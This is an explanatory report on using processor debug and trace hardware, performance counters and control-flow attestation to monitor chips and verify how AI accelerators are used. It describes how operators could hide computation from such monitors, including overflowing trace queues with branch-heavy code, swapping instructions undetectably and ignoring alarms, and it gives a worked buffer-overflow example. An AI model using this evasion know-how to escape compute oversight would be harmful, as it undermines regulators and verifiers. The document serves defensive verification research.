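# Verifying deployed AI chips through their built-in debug and trace hardware

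## Debug and trace hardware, and the idea of using it to check AI chips

Debug hardware is circuitry on a chip that lets engineers observe the chip, halt it or run it one step at a time after manufacture. They ordinarily use it to find faults. Every Arm processor core contains some, according to *Learn the architecture* (2025), a guide from Arm, which licenses its processor designs to many chip makers. Security researchers have proposed using the same circuits to watch a processor in service for signs that someone has subverted its software or that the hardware departs from its design. It might also be possible to use them to check claims about AI accelerators, the chips that run the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of the experiments so far concern small processors, so anyone applying their results to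 AI accelerators has to justify each step of the inference.

### Who makes a system-on-chip

A system-on-chip (SoC) connects processors, memory controllers and other blocks on one chip through an internal network. *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and colleagues, 2017) counts the main processor as one of about a hundred blocks, alongside signal processors, controllers and converters between analogue and digital signals.

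Few firms design all of these themselves. The firm that puts the chip together, the integrator, writes the specification, lists the blocks it needs, develops some in-house and licenses the rest as third-party cores. Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, describe three forms of third-party core. A soft core is source code in a hardware description language, a firm core is a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and a hard core is a finished physical layout. Even a soft core can run to thousands of lines, and Nahiyan and colleagues assume that the integrator knows only at a high level what a third-party core is supposed to do, and not how it works.

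The integrator then merges the blocks, tests the combined design, translates it into gates, adds circuits for testing, draws up the layout and sends it to a factory. Nahiyan and colleagues note that integrators often outsource the addition of test circuits to firms that specialise in test and debug structures. These firms get access to the whole design, so they count as untrusted in the paper's threat model. A verifier (the party that wants to know whether a claim about a chip or its workload is true) should therefore find out who added the debug hardware before relying on it.

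Most chip firms no longer own a factory. *Designing Secure Interconnects for Modern Microelectronics* (2023) attributes this to the rising price of fabrication, which has led firms to send their designs to foundries abroad. A rogue foundry could copy the design, produce more chips than the customer ordered, or insert a hardware Trojan, which is malicious logic hidden in a chip's design or added during manufacture. The firms that test, package and configure the chip come after the foundry, along with the equipment makers, the suppliers of operating systems and other software, and finally the operator, who runs the chip.

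The chain for AI accelerators has the same structure, with fewer firms at each link. The vendor, the firm that designs and sells the accelerator, takes the integrator's place. Nvidia is the main example, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC does most of the manufacturing.

Security researchers have to decide which of these parties to trust. *DiSPEL* (2023), a scheme for enforcing security rules on a chip's internal bus, makes the common assumption that the integrator is trustworthy and the bought cores are trustworthy to varying degrees. This assumption suits an integrator protecting its own product, but it is much less suitable for a government that doubts the vendor, because the government needs to check the integrator's claims too.

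### Why the circuits exist and why they stay

Before a chip is manufactured, engineers test its design in simulation, where they can read virtually any internal signal. But Mishra and colleagues estimate that detailed simulation is roughly a billion times slower than the finished chip, so an operating system that boots within seconds on the chip would take years in simulation. Emulators built from reprogrammable chips run a hundred to a thousand times faster than simulators, but they let engineers observe only hundreds or thousands of signals, which must be chosen beforehand. Some faults are therefore found only when the real chip runs real software, and engineers can then observe only about a hundred of its billions of signals in any one run.

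A signal can be observed only if the designers have routed it to an output pin or a dedicated memory, and they have to do this before they know which faults will turn up. Mishra and colleagues report that the choice of signals rests mainly on designers' experience. Correcting a poor choice requires a new version of the silicon, which is usually impractical. Firms give up considerable silicon area to make more signals observable, with estimates of 20 percent or more in some cases. What a verifier can later see of a chip therefore depends on what its designers thought useful for finding bugs, and they probably did not consider what inspectors would need.

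Manufacturers leave the debug and trace circuits in chips after sale because the chips still contain faults. When a customer reports a malfunction, the manufacturer has to diagnose it and devise a patch, often in a hurry, since attackers may exploit a fault once it becomes public. *SoC Security Through the Life Cycle*, a slide deck by Backer, Hély and Karri, shows how the users of debug hardware change over a chip's life. During validation, they are the integrator, the equipment maker and the contractor that tests and assembles the chip. In the field, operating-system vendors and software developers also use it. The integrator and the equipment maker still need access when the chip is retired. Attackers can use the same access, so manufacturers restrict it.

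### Four facilities

Engineers look inside a chip by several routes, which differ in what they show and in whether the chip can go on working meanwhile.

Scan chains are mainly for testing chips at the factory. A chip keeps its state in one-bit storage cells, and in test mode extra wiring joins these cells end to end. A tester can shift a pattern of bits in at one end, let the logic run for one clock cycle, and shift the contents out at the other. If a manufacturing defect holds a wire permanently at zero, some of the bits that come out will differ from those of a sound chip. The cells cannot operate normally while they pass bits along the chain.

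Halting debug is the debug feature programmers know best. An external debugger connects through JTAG, a standard serial port that needs only a few pins, and takes control of the processor. Suppose a program crashes whenever it closes a file. The engineer sets a breakpoint at the start of the closing routine and runs the program. When the core stops there, she can read its registers and memory, change a value, and continue one instruction at a time. McCann (2015) classes this method as invasive in *How to debug*, an introduction to Arm's debug and trace technology. For chips with several cores, Arm provides circuits that pass the halt from one core to the others, so they all stop at nearly the same time.

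Trace is a record of what a block did, which hardware produces while the block keeps running. A trace unit is a circuit beside a core that selects and compresses the signals for the record, then sends them to memory on the chip or to equipment outside it. Trace helps engineers diagnose faults that disappear when the processor is halted. If a network driver drops a packet once a day under heavy load, an engineer can leave the trace running until a drop occurs, then read back the instructions that led up to it. McCann describes trace as non-invasive, with the processor running at full speed.

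Performance counters provide much less information than trace, but with little overhead. Each is a register that counts one kind of hardware event, such as instructions executed or memory reads. An engineer investigating a slow program might count how often the core failed to find its data in the cache, the small, fast memory close by. The count doesn't show which instructions caused the misses or in what order they occurred. Counters and trace can also work together. Arm's system, for example, can use an event such as a cache miss to filter what the trace unit records.

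Some researchers began with the test circuits, although trace and counters seem better suited to checking a chip while it is in use, because ordinary scan and halting debug both interrupt its work.

### The idea of reuse

Under IEEE 1500, a common test standard, each core has a wrapper that gives access to its inputs and outputs. In *Reusing the IEEE 1500 design for test infrastructure for security monitoring*, Backer, Hely and Karri (2014) argued that these wrappers could support security monitoring with little extra hardware. In *On enhancing the debug architecture of a system-on-chip to detect software attacks*, Backer, Hély and Karri (2015) aimed to use debug hardware to detect attacks on software as it runs, without altering the cores that the integrator had bought from others.

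Their motive becomes clearer from the defences they wanted to improve on, which Backer and colleagues review in the slides:

- A memory protection unit stops peripherals from reading or overwriting memory they have no business with. On a typical USB block its area cost came to 62 percent.
- Marking memory as non-executable prevents an attacker from running code that he has smuggled in as data. It does not prevent him from stringing together pieces of code that are already there.
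- Randomising the addresses of code makes such pieces harder to find, until a memory leak gives the addresses away.
- Control-flow checking compares each jump a program makes with its control-flow graph, a map of the jumps it may legally make between its straight-line blocks of code. This approach addresses both injected and reused code, but it requires new instructions inside the processor core.

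The last of these is the main obstacle, because an integrator usually cannot change the inside of a third-party core. But the defences all depend on observing memory transfers or the order of execution while the software runs, and the debug hardware already makes this possible. It can output the address of the current instruction, the instructions executed and the identity of the running process from a processor core, as well as the addresses and data of memory transfers from the internal network. The 2015 design therefore leaves the cores unchanged and adds circuits beside the debug hardware to compare the run with a reference model, which is a stored description of correct behaviour.

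*Exploiting Design-for-debug for Flexible SoC Security Architecture* (Basak, Bhunia and Ray, 2016) proposes reusing debug circuits for a different reason. Other schemes put a custom security wrapper around every block, which takes up chip area. Using the debug circuits instead saves some of that hardware, and engineers can reconfigure them in the field to change a security policy after the chip is sold.

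Neither proposal works on an unmodified chip. A design with "no changes to the cores" still changes the silicon around them, and designers have to make those changes before manufacture. Accelerators already in data centres therefore could not receive a monitor of this type. A verifier would have to rely on their existing trace units and counters, which may provide little information. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) found that off-the-shelf general-purpose chips offer only limited means of observation, and that observation is even harder where physical access to the trace port is unavailable or too expensive.

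### Why anyone wants to verify the use of AI chips

Governments and researchers are interested in AI chips because chips are easier to track than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and they come from a handful of firms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025), which draws on an August 2024 workshop, lists claims that an outside party might want to confirm: how much computation a training run used, how many accelerators were linked together, and where the chips are. One reason to check such claims is to support export controls, since there is evidence of large-scale diversion of chips to countries subject to them. Another is that a developer or state that suspects its rivals of breaking a rule has a motive to break it too, and reliable evidence of compliance could weaken that motive. The paper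 also points out that some verification mechanisms could build on features that chips already have instead of requiring new hardware. Debug and trace circuits might be one such feature, though this is an inference from their use elsewhere.

### Three questions under one word

"Verification" can mean quite different things in this area. Suppose an operator launches a kernel, a program that performs one operation on an accelerator, to multiply two large matrices.

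Chip designers mostly ask whether the hardware behaved as specified. Here that means the accelerator computed the right matrix product and did nothing else, such as copying the matrices where an outsider could read them. Designers usually check this by comparing the hardware with a trusted reference, but Nahiyan and colleagues stress that none exists for purchased cores. Checking the outputs does not solve this problem. In discussing testing before manufacture, *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) observes that many security violations are silent, and that a leak of confidential data may leave every output correct.

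The program question is whether the declared program ran. Even an accelerator in perfect order may run a different kernel from the one the operator named. Inspecting the program file before launch would not be enough, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in a running program to insert code. Backer, Hély and Karri addressed this question for ordinary processors in 2015. A positive answer depends on the debug hardware's output being correct, so part of the hardware question must be answered too.

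The rule question, whether the workload obeyed a rule, is the one regulators care about. US Executive Order 14110, for example, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nothing in a matrix multiplication shows whether it belongs to such a run. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one accelerator would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 would need less than twelve days. Someone therefore has to collect evidence from many chips over days or weeks and add it up without missing any. An operator could run exactly the program it declared, on fault-free hardware, and still break the rule by using more chips than it reported.

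## How trace hardware observes a processor without changing it

A trace unit receives far more information from a processor core than it can send off the chip, so much of its design concerns what to leave out. A verifier has to know what a trace omits before treating it as evidence.

### From the core to the buffer

In *Towards a hardware-assisted information flow tracking ecosystem for ARM processors*, Wahab, Cotret and colleagues (2018) used CoreSight, Arm's family of debug and trace circuits, on a Zynq. This commercial chip combines two Arm Cortex-A9 cores with programmable logic, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The group wanted to detect attacks by following data through a running program. They could not change the cores' circuitry, so they had to use the signals the chip already provided.

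When a core executes a branch, an instruction that may send the program to a different address, wires carry the instruction's address and type to the trace unit beside the core. This connection has to be fast because in most designs it delivers a large amount of data every clock cycle, according to RISC-V International, which maintains an open instruction set for processors. The trace unit can first filter out everything outside a chosen range of addresses or a chosen process. It then compresses the remaining data into packets and puts them on a trace bus.

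A funnel merges the packets from the two cores into one stream, and a replicator then copies the stream to two destinations. One is the Embedded Trace Buffer, a 4 KB memory on the chip. The other is the Trace Port Interface Unit, an output port that can pass the stream to the programmable logic. Wahab and colleagues designed a decoder circuit for this logic.

Other processor families use a similar design. Intel's Processor Trace can write its packets to ordinary memory or to a dedicated port, according to *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (de Clercq and Verbauwhede, 2017), which reviews 21 hardware designs that check the jumps a program makes. RISC-V has two standard formats, E-Trace and N-Trace, which take the same signals from the core and encode them differently. A third specification from RISC-V International, the Trace Control Interface, defines how software controls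 trace units for both formats. It has chapters on a funnel, a memory for storing the trace, a block that drives output pins, and a bridge to Arm's trace bus.

### Compression, and a program decoded by hand

A trace unit reports only the parts of a program's execution path that cannot be determined from the program binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor executes. Most instructions run in the order they are stored, so the binary already shows their sequence. For a conditional branch, the trace unit reports whether the program took the branch, which needs one bit. For an indirect branch, whose target address is held in a register, it reports that address. An interrupt can arrive between any two instructions, so the trace unit also reports where normal execution stopped and gives some indication of where execution went next. A decoder, usually software on another computer,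 combines these reports with the binary to reconstruct the path.

Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, print a compiled routine of ten instructions that is short enough to decode by hand. It takes two inputs, *a* in register r0 and *b* in register r1, and calls a function named *act* if both are zero. Here it is with the instructions in words and the addresses in hexadecimal:

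```
40   if r0 is not zero, jump to 4c
42   do nothing
44   if r1 is not zero, jump to 52
46   do nothing
48   jump to act
4c   do nothing
4e   do nothing
50   return to the caller
52   do nothing
54   jump to 4e
```

Suppose that the caller resumes at address 80, and that the trace of one call contains a start address of 40, the outcomes "not taken" and "taken", and the target address 80. The decoder proceeds as follows:

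1. At 40 the binary has a conditional branch. The decoder uses the first outcome, "not taken", and moves on to 42.
2. The instruction at 42 is not a branch, so execution must have continued to 44. The branch there uses up the second outcome, "taken", which leads to 52.
3. From 52 the program continued to 54, an unconditional jump whose target is part of the instruction. The decoder needs no help from the trace to follow it to 4e and then 50.
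4. The return at 50 goes to an address that the binary does not contain. The decoder takes it from the trace and continues at 80.

The decoder has recovered a path of seven instructions from two bits and one address. Real packets also contain synchronisation points, and the decoder needs the surrounding instructions to interpret branch outcomes in Arm's current format. With some trace units, the unit and the decoder each keep a list of pending calls, and the unit sends a return address only when the return does not match the list.

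*Efficient Trace for RISC-V* (Laghi, Manoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an E-Trace unit built for CVA6, an open RISC-V core. The unit compressed traces by an average of 95.1 percent compared with recording every instruction in full.

This compression creates a problem for a verifier, because the trace contains no copy of the instructions. Suppose an operator replaces the do-nothing instruction at 42 with one of the same length that writes r1 to memory. The branches and their outcomes stay the same, so the trace does too, and the decoder reconstructs the declared program even though a different one ran. Weiss and Schulz use a cryptographic hash or a build identifier to check that the binary given to the decoder is the one used in the run, but they were testing their own software. A verifier who distrusts the operator would need separate evidence of what the chip had loaded, such as an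 attestation, which is a signed statement by the chip about its identity, software or state.

### How fast a buffer fills

The amount of trace depends heavily on the program. In a second paper, Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *CTTE*, describe an open trace unit for RISC-V cores and measure how many bits of trace each executed instruction costs. They kept the core, the trace unit and its settings the same and changed only the program. The rate of trace data in bytes per second is then

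bits per instruction × instructions per second ÷ 8.

The table applies this formula to a core that executes a billion instructions per second, using the measurements with all compression features on. The last column gives the time the trace would take to fill a 4 KB buffer, the same size as the Zynq's.

| Program | Bits per instruction (measured) | Trace data per second | Time to fill 4 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
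| Simple loop | 0.206 | 26 MB | 159 microseconds |
| CoreMark, a processor benchmark | 0.726 | 91 MB | 45 microseconds |
| SQLite, a database | 1.784 | 223 MB | 18 microseconds |
| Pointer chasing | 4.900 | 613 MB | 6.7 microseconds |

These figures are rough because they combine the bits per instruction of RISC-V's N-Trace format with the buffer of an Arm system, and the speed is assumed. The faster of the two cores that Weiss and Schulz tested produced 14 to 178 kB of trace per second for each megahertz of clock frequency, or 14 to 178 MB per second at one gigahertz. This is less than in the table because the core completed fewer than one instruction per cycle.

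The amount of trace per instruction rose mainly with hard-to-predict indirect branches, rather than with conditional branches, which made up 12 to 16 percent of the instructions in all four programs. Each time the target of an indirect branch is hard to predict, the trace unit has to send an address. Pointer chasing, in which the data determine where the program goes next, therefore produces a lot of trace. An idle operating system also produces a lot, at around 3 bits per instruction, because it does little but loop, handle timer interrupts and run the scheduler. A verifier therefore could not assume that an idle machine produces a small trace.

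A buffer of a few kilobytes is useful to an engineer who can stop the recording just after a fault, but much less useful for showing what a processor did all day. At the rates in the table, one core would produce between 2.2 and 53 terabytes of trace in 24 hours. This data would have to be moved off the chip or analysed on it as it arrives.

### Filtering and lost packets

Engineers can fit more of a process's execution into a trace buffer by recording only that process. Weiss and Schulz ran two equally active Linux processes and captured the trace in a 1 MiB buffer. Without a filter, the buffer held 96,384 instructions from the process of interest. When they set the trace unit to record only that process, the buffer held 192,768, exactly twice as many, and the decoder reconstructed none from the other process. The filter saves space because the trace unit never generates the unwanted packets.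 This also saves bandwidth on the trace bus, which a filter placed after the bus could not do.

The filter must identify a process by a number that the core supplies, and the right number differs between cores. On one core, the usual identifier was fixed at zero width, so Weiss and Schulz used the physical address of the process's page table instead. They also warn that a trace unit that compares too few bits of the identifier can record the wrong process without reporting an error. An operator who sets the filters decides which activity is recorded, so a verifier would need reliable evidence of the settings as well as the trace. This is an inference from how filters work, and Weiss and Schulz did not test it.

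Packets can also be lost by accident. A circular buffer overwrites its oldest contents when it is full, which spoiled 9 of 420 randomised runs in the *CTTE* tests. Packets can be lost earlier, inside the trace unit, if the core generates them faster than the output accepts them. The unit's queue can hold short bursts, but a long burst overflows it.

A well-designed trace unit marks the gap left by lost packets. In *CTTE*, an overflow produces an error message that lists the types of packet lost, followed by a synchronisation message with a full address from which the decoder can restart. The decoder cannot recover the instructions in the gap. Compression also requires the trace unit and the decoder to hold identical copies of some state, such as the list of pending calls. If a gap resets one copy but not the other, the decoder resumes at the right address and then decodes later branches incorrectly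 without reporting an error.

Trace units also send synchronisation messages at regular intervals, in case a loss goes unmarked. But these messages take up bandwidth. With a slow output, sending them at the shortest interval the hardware allows caused 790 overflow announcements in about 100,000 instructions, while sending one every 1,024 instructions caused none.

Trace data can also be lost after it leaves the trace unit. Some of the designs that de Clercq and Verbauwhede review feed the trace to a monitoring circuit, which compares it with the program's legal jumps. In one, the monitor ran at 90 MHz and the processor at 200 MHz. A queue in front of the monitor helps for a while, but enough branches in a short time will fill it, and the monitor then drops packets. De Clercq and Verbauwhede note that an attacker could deliberately attack at such a moment. An operator who wanted to hide a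 computation might likewise surround it with code that branches heavily, although if the gap is marked, the verifier would at least know that something is missing.

A trace without error messages also does not prove much on its own. As a control, Weiss and Schulz connected two trace units to the same core instead of separate cores. The decoder reported two gapless sources and no errors. They found the fault only with a test that required each core's addresses to lie in the region where its program was. In another test, they altered single bytes of a trace, and the decoder detected 25 of 40 alterations in its default setting for operating-system traces. Trace formats help decoders handle accidental transmission errors, but protection against deliberate edits would have to come from something else, such as a digital signature.

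### An experiment on a Cortex-M7

The ten-instruction routine above comes from a test of how much a trace can show about source code. Standards for safety-critical software, such as aircraft control, can require evidence that tests have exercised every condition in a decision. Weiss and Schulz wanted to get this evidence from a trace without making the program write counters to memory.

The paper's example is the decision to call *act* if *a* and *b* are both zero. An optimising compiler normally combines *a* and *b* into one value and tests it with a single conditional branch, so the trace cannot show which input prevented the call. The paper's method therefore changes the source code before compilation so that each condition keeps its own branch. The method also inserts the do-nothing instructions in the listing as markers.

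The modified program ran on a board with an Arm Cortex-M7 processor at 600 MHz. The trace went to a 2 KB on-chip buffer, which the board's ordinary debug adapter read out without an external trace port. The program processed three pairs of inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 7), four times each. These twelve calls produced 128 bytes of trace, well below the buffer's capacity. The decoder found 43 packets and expanded them into 80 elements, with no sign of overflow. A second decoder, reported to be independently implemented, reconstructed the same sequence of instruction addresses.

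The trace was enough to recover the result of each condition in each call and the order in which calls with different outcomes occurred. The program tested *b* in eight of the twelve calls, because in the other four *a* was not zero, which already settled the decision.

The trace was not enough to recover the inputs. The first branch tests whether *a* is zero, so *a* must be zero if the branch is not taken but could be any non-zero number if it is. Calls with the inputs (1, 7) and (3, 0) would leave the same trace. In the normal optimised build, (0, 1) and (1, 7) would also look the same, although different conditions prevented the call to *act*.

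The experiment is sound evidence that an ordinary microcontroller can produce a decodable trace with cheap equipment, but it was very small. The program took at least 508 clock cycles for each set of three calls, so the run lasted only a few microseconds. At the same density of packets, the 2 KB buffer would cover about 50 microseconds. The test involved one decision, and nobody tried to deceive the observer. Both authors work for Accemic, a firm that makes trace tools and has applied for a patent on the method of modifying the source code.

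### What is missing from the trace

A trace of this kind records control flow, the order in which a processor executes instructions. It does not contain the values in registers or memory, which limits what a verifier can learn about computations such as those in AI. When a processor multiplies two matrices with ordinary nested loops, the branches depend on the sizes of the matrices and not on the numbers in them, so any two multiplications of the same size leave the same control-flow trace. A verifier could infer that a multiplication of that size took place, but not whether it was part of training a neural network or forecasting the weather.

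Some instructions also hide a decision from the trace. A conditional select chooses between two values without branching, so the trace shows that the instruction ran but not which value it chose. Weiss and Schulz show that compilers for both Arm and Intel processors produce such instructions from a simple choice in the source code.

Some trace units can also record data. Version 2 of the E-Trace standard, from May 2022, includes data trace, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manage Your Risk In RISC-V*, an article that promotes Siemens's trace products. But data values do not compress the way branch outcomes do. If one instruction in five loads an eight-byte value, the values alone take 12.8 bits per instruction before compression, more than twice the highest figure in the table above. A core executing a billion instructions per second would then produce 1.6 GB of data values per second,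 plus addresses. Engineers generally use data trace only for selected addresses.

Other gaps concern the control flow itself. Several designs in the survey by de Clercq and Verbauwhede keep a protected list of return addresses and check each return against it. For this, the monitor must know which branches are calls and where they are. CoreSight gives the target address of an indirect branch, but for a direct branch it gives only the direction. A software decoder could work out the rest from the binary. A monitor on the chip has to keep pace with the processor, so the designers looked for quicker ways to supply the information:

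- One design by Lee and colleagues analyses the binary in advance and stores the type, source and target of every branch in main memory. The binary grew by 145.5 percent and the program ran 2.4 percent slower, mostly because the monitor and the processor competed for the memory.
- Another replaces each call with an indirect jump through an address unique to that call. CoreSight reports this address, which identifies the call. The code grew by 16.6 percent and ran 3 percent slower.
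- A third modifies the debug interface so that it outputs more information, and also makes the program send the boundaries of its functions to the monitor. The slowdown was below 2 percent.
- BBB-CFI, a design for Intel processors, adds a two-bit field for the type of branch to the registers that hold the 16 most recent branches.

The survey describes changes to the debug unit as unsatisfactory, since the point of using it was to leave bought blocks unaltered. Wahab and colleagues could not make such changes on the Zynq, and they too relied on software analysis to supply what the trace lacked. But analysis of a binary can recover only facts about the program, such as whether an instruction is a call. It cannot show which number a register held at a given moment unless the program fixes that number or a later branch reveals it.

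### How non-intrusive trace is

Engineers commonly call trace non-intrusive. The term fits the Zynq well in the narrow sense that the processor keeps running with an unmodified core. Wahab and colleagues found that the CoreSight components added negligible overhead on MiBench, a set of small benchmark programs, but they had not yet tested the worst case.

Trace circuits take up silicon. The trace unit that Laghi and colleagues built added 9.2 percent to the resources of the processor subsystem. A small version of the *CTTE* unit would take up 14 to 15 percent of the logic area of a core able to run Linux, but 102 percent of the area of a much simpler core, excluding its caches. Such percentages therefore mean little without knowing the core. A verifier would add no area to a chip that already contains a trace unit.

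The term fits less well when the trace has to contain more than control flow. The Cortex-M7 test did not change the processor but did change the program, adding an average of 22 cycles per call. The designs with rewritten calls also changed the program. The design with stored branch data slowed the processor through the memory they shared, and any trace unit that writes to main memory could do the same.

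Leaving the processor undisturbed is also hard to reconcile with a demand for a complete record. When the queue is full and packets arrive faster than the output can take them, the trace unit must either lose some or make the core wait. The RISC-V standards include waiting as an option, but Weiss and Schulz left it out of their unit and accepted marked gaps in the record. Janarthanam, Behl and colleagues (2025), who designed a trace system for fast RISC-V cores at the chip firm Tenstorrent, detect stalls early to prevent packet loss and use fast on-chip memory as a buffer in front of the slower system memory. A larger buffer only postpones the choice if the core produces packets too quickly for long enough. A verifier who insists on a record without gaps may have to let the trace hardware slow the processor, and the operator would have to accept the loss of speed.

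## Comparing an observed run with a reference model

A decoded trace shows the path a program took through its code, and a monitor needs a reference model to tell whether that path was allowed. Backer, Hély and Karri stored their model beside the program and looked up each step in it while the processor was running. Other groups send the trace to a remote computer or reduce it to a few counts. The methods differ in the resources they need and in the kinds of incorrect runs they fail to catch.

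### The monitor of Backer, Hély and Karri

Before the program runs, Backer and colleagues extract the software's control-flow graph, which maps the legal jumps between blocks of code. They use this graph to build a table of signatures. Each signature is a short number that a hash function computes from the addresses of blocks, and it is unrelated to the digital signatures that prove who sent a message. They then encrypt the table and add it to the program's binary, so that the reference model is distributed with the software.

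During the run, a circuit that the designers call a security monitoring module takes block addresses and process identifiers from the debug hardware and uses them as follows:

1. It compares the process identifier with one held in a buffer, presumably so that it does not check one program against another program's table.
2. It puts the block address through the hash function to get the signature of the actual run.
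3. It looks up the expected signature in a small cache, and turns to main memory if the cache does not hold it.
4. It compares the two signatures and raises an alarm if they differ.

According to *On enhancing the debug architecture of a system-on-chip to detect software attacks*, the alarm goes to a trusted process in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. This would be of little use to a verifier who distrusts the operator, because the operator controls the operating system and could ignore the alarm.

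The paper reports an overhead of 9 percent in area and power relative to "a low-cost processor core", and no effect on the running software. The same circuits would take up a smaller share of a larger core. The slides by Backer and colleagues also give an overhead of 6 percent relative to an ARM9 processor, but for a different circuit that limits what each debugger may see.

To evaluate the monitor, the group simulated a 64-bit Atom processor running MiBench and SPEC CPU 2006, a suite of larger applications. They tried several versions of the signature cache to find a good compromise between hit rate, access time and area. The slides do not report the hit rates or the share of attacks detected, and they list the effect on performance as still to be evaluated. The 9 percent figure therefore measures the monitor's overhead and is not evidence of how well it detects attacks.

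The monitor needs a high hit rate to keep up with the processor. Suppose, for illustration, that a core executes a billion instructions per second in blocks of five, so the monitor must look up 200 million signatures per second, and that each miss takes 100 nanoseconds to resolve. If 1 percent of lookups miss, the monitor spends a fifth of its time waiting for memory. If 5 percent miss, it spends all its time waiting and falls behind.

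### An example with four blocks

A login routine might have four blocks. Block A, at address 10, compares the typed password with a stored one. Block B, at 20, opens a session, and block C, at 30, writes a refusal. Block D, at 40, returns to the caller. The routine has four legal jumps. A toy signature for each jump is the remainder when three times the source address plus the target address is divided by 97.

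| Legal jump | Calculation | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 × 10 + 20 = 50 | 50 |
| A to C | 3 × 10 + 30 = 60 | 60 |
| B to D | 3 × 20 + 40 = 100 | 3 |
| C to D | 3 × 30 + 40 = 130 | 33 |

An attacker types a wrong password and a very long user name. Block C copies the name into a buffer too small for it, and the excess overwrites the stored address that should take the program to D. The attacker has chosen the excess so that the program jumps to B instead. The signature of this jump is 3 × 30 + 20 = 110, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 97. The only legal signature for a jump out of C is 33, so the monitor raises an alarm.

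Another attacker uses an overflow in block A to replace the stored password with one of his own. The comparison now succeeds, and the program goes from A to B to D with the signatures 50 and 3, which are both in the table. The attacker gets a session without knowing the original password, and the monitor raises no alarm because every jump was legal.

The toy signature also fails to distinguish some illegal jumps from legal ones. A jump from C to address 137 gives 227, which leaves a remainder of 33, the same as the legal jump to D. A real monitor needs a hash function whose collisions are rare and hard for attackers to find.

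### Monitors on the bus

Some attacks don't show up in the processor's control flow. A USB device might read a secret key directly from memory, or overwrite a register that sets the system's address mapping. Backer and colleagues therefore propose a separate monitor for the system bus, which taps the addresses, data and control signals of memory transfers. The monitor's reference model would have to describe which block may read or write which addresses, rather than which jumps are legal.

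A bus monitor cannot observe every change the processor makes to memory. Many processors use write-back caches, which keep changed data inside the processor and copy it to main memory only later. *Extrax* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2015) found that these caches seriously undermine monitors that watch the bus to protect an operating system's kernel, and proposed an extra hardware unit to extract the cached information. A transfer started by a USB device would still cross the bus. But if malicious code on the processor changed a value and restored it before the cache copied it to main memory, the bus monitor might miss both changes.

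The reference model can also cover data. In *Hardware-assisted Remote Runtime Attestation for Critical Embedded Systems*, Geden and Rasmussen attach a security module to the bus of a small device. They load the module with a graph in which some instructions are annotated with notes such as "writes variable 1" or "reads variable 1". When an annotated instruction writes a variable, the module keeps its own copy of the value. When the program reads the variable, the module compares the value on the bus with the copy. For arrays, it stores a checksum instead.

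Geden and Rasmussen illustrate the need for this with a menu that lets a user choose between two harmless commands. An overflow replaces the command names in memory, and the program then runs whatever the attacker wrote while following the same path as in a legitimate run. The module would detect that the names had changed since the program last wrote them. It would detect the replaced password in the four-block example in the same way, if the password were one of its chosen variables.

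This extra coverage requires a simple program. Geden and Rasmussen assume that it has a single thread, no recursion and no indirect jumps, and they use its source code to match instructions to variables. The module also accepts any value that a permitted instruction writes, so if the program calculates a wrong value from a malicious input and stores it in the usual way, the copy will be wrong too and the two will still match.

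### Sending the log to a remote verifier

Ordinary attestation shows which program a device has loaded. Control-flow attestation adds an authenticated record of the path the program took. The device only collects this evidence, and a verifier elsewhere holds the reference model and compares the evidence with it. When the parties distrust each other, this division works better than an alarm inside the operator's own system.

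*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) implements such a system on a commercial microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M33 core. It works without debug hardware by modifying the program before installation so that every branch whose outcome is not fixed in advance calls a logging routine. The routine runs in TrustZone, a part of the processor's hardware and memory that ordinary software cannot reach.

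Before the program starts, the trusted software computes a hash of all ordinary program memory and locks that memory against changes. It sends a report when the program ends, the log is full, or a timer runs out (five seconds in the prototype). Each report contains the log and an authentication code computed over the log, the hash and a fresh number from the verifier. The fresh number prevents an attacker from passing off an old report as new. The program remains stopped until the verifier answers. If the verifier finds a violation, the trusted software can shut the device down or erase the compromised program.

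The measured overhead depends on how often the program branches. Caulfield and colleagues tested eight small programs. Logging alone increased the running time of an ultrasonic sensor program from 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds and that of an array search program from 0.6 to 13.4 milliseconds. The whole procedure, from the verifier's request to the last report, added about 12.5 to 268 milliseconds, and when the log was large, most of that time was spent transmitting it. A trace unit could eliminate the time spent on the added calls, but the log would still have to reach the verifier intact.

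There is much less evidence on detection. In the test, a malicious input overwrote a return address and sent the program into an endless loop. The verifier found the wrong address in the log. But this was a single exploit in a program that the group had written to be vulnerable, so the result does not give a detection rate.

What the verifier can conclude also depends on the form of the log. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, compare three forms:

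- A hash of the whole path takes up almost no space. The verifier, however, has to generate legal paths until one produces the same hash. A program with 40 independent two-way branches in a row has about 1.1 trillion of them. If the path was illegal, the verifier learns that something went wrong but has practically no way to find out what.
- A full log contains the target of every branch that the binary does not settle. It allows the verifier to find the exact jump at which the run left the model, but it needs the most memory and bandwidth.
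- A hybrid lists calls and jumps but combines all the function returns into one hash. If the hash is wrong, the verifier knows that some return was corrupted and cannot tell which.

Function returns need an extra check even with a full log. If two parts of a program call the same function, the control-flow graph must allow it to return to either one, so an attacker could call the function from one and make it return to the other. The verifier detects this by replaying the run with its own list of pending calls, known as a shadow stack.

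### Checking counts instead of a path

*HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters instead of a log to check a program in an enclave, an isolated environment that even the operating system cannot read. Whenever the program passes control outside the enclave, trusted software records the counters and the current instruction address. The enclave's shared memory is supposed to stay locked until the check succeeds, so that a hijacked program cannot leak anything before then.

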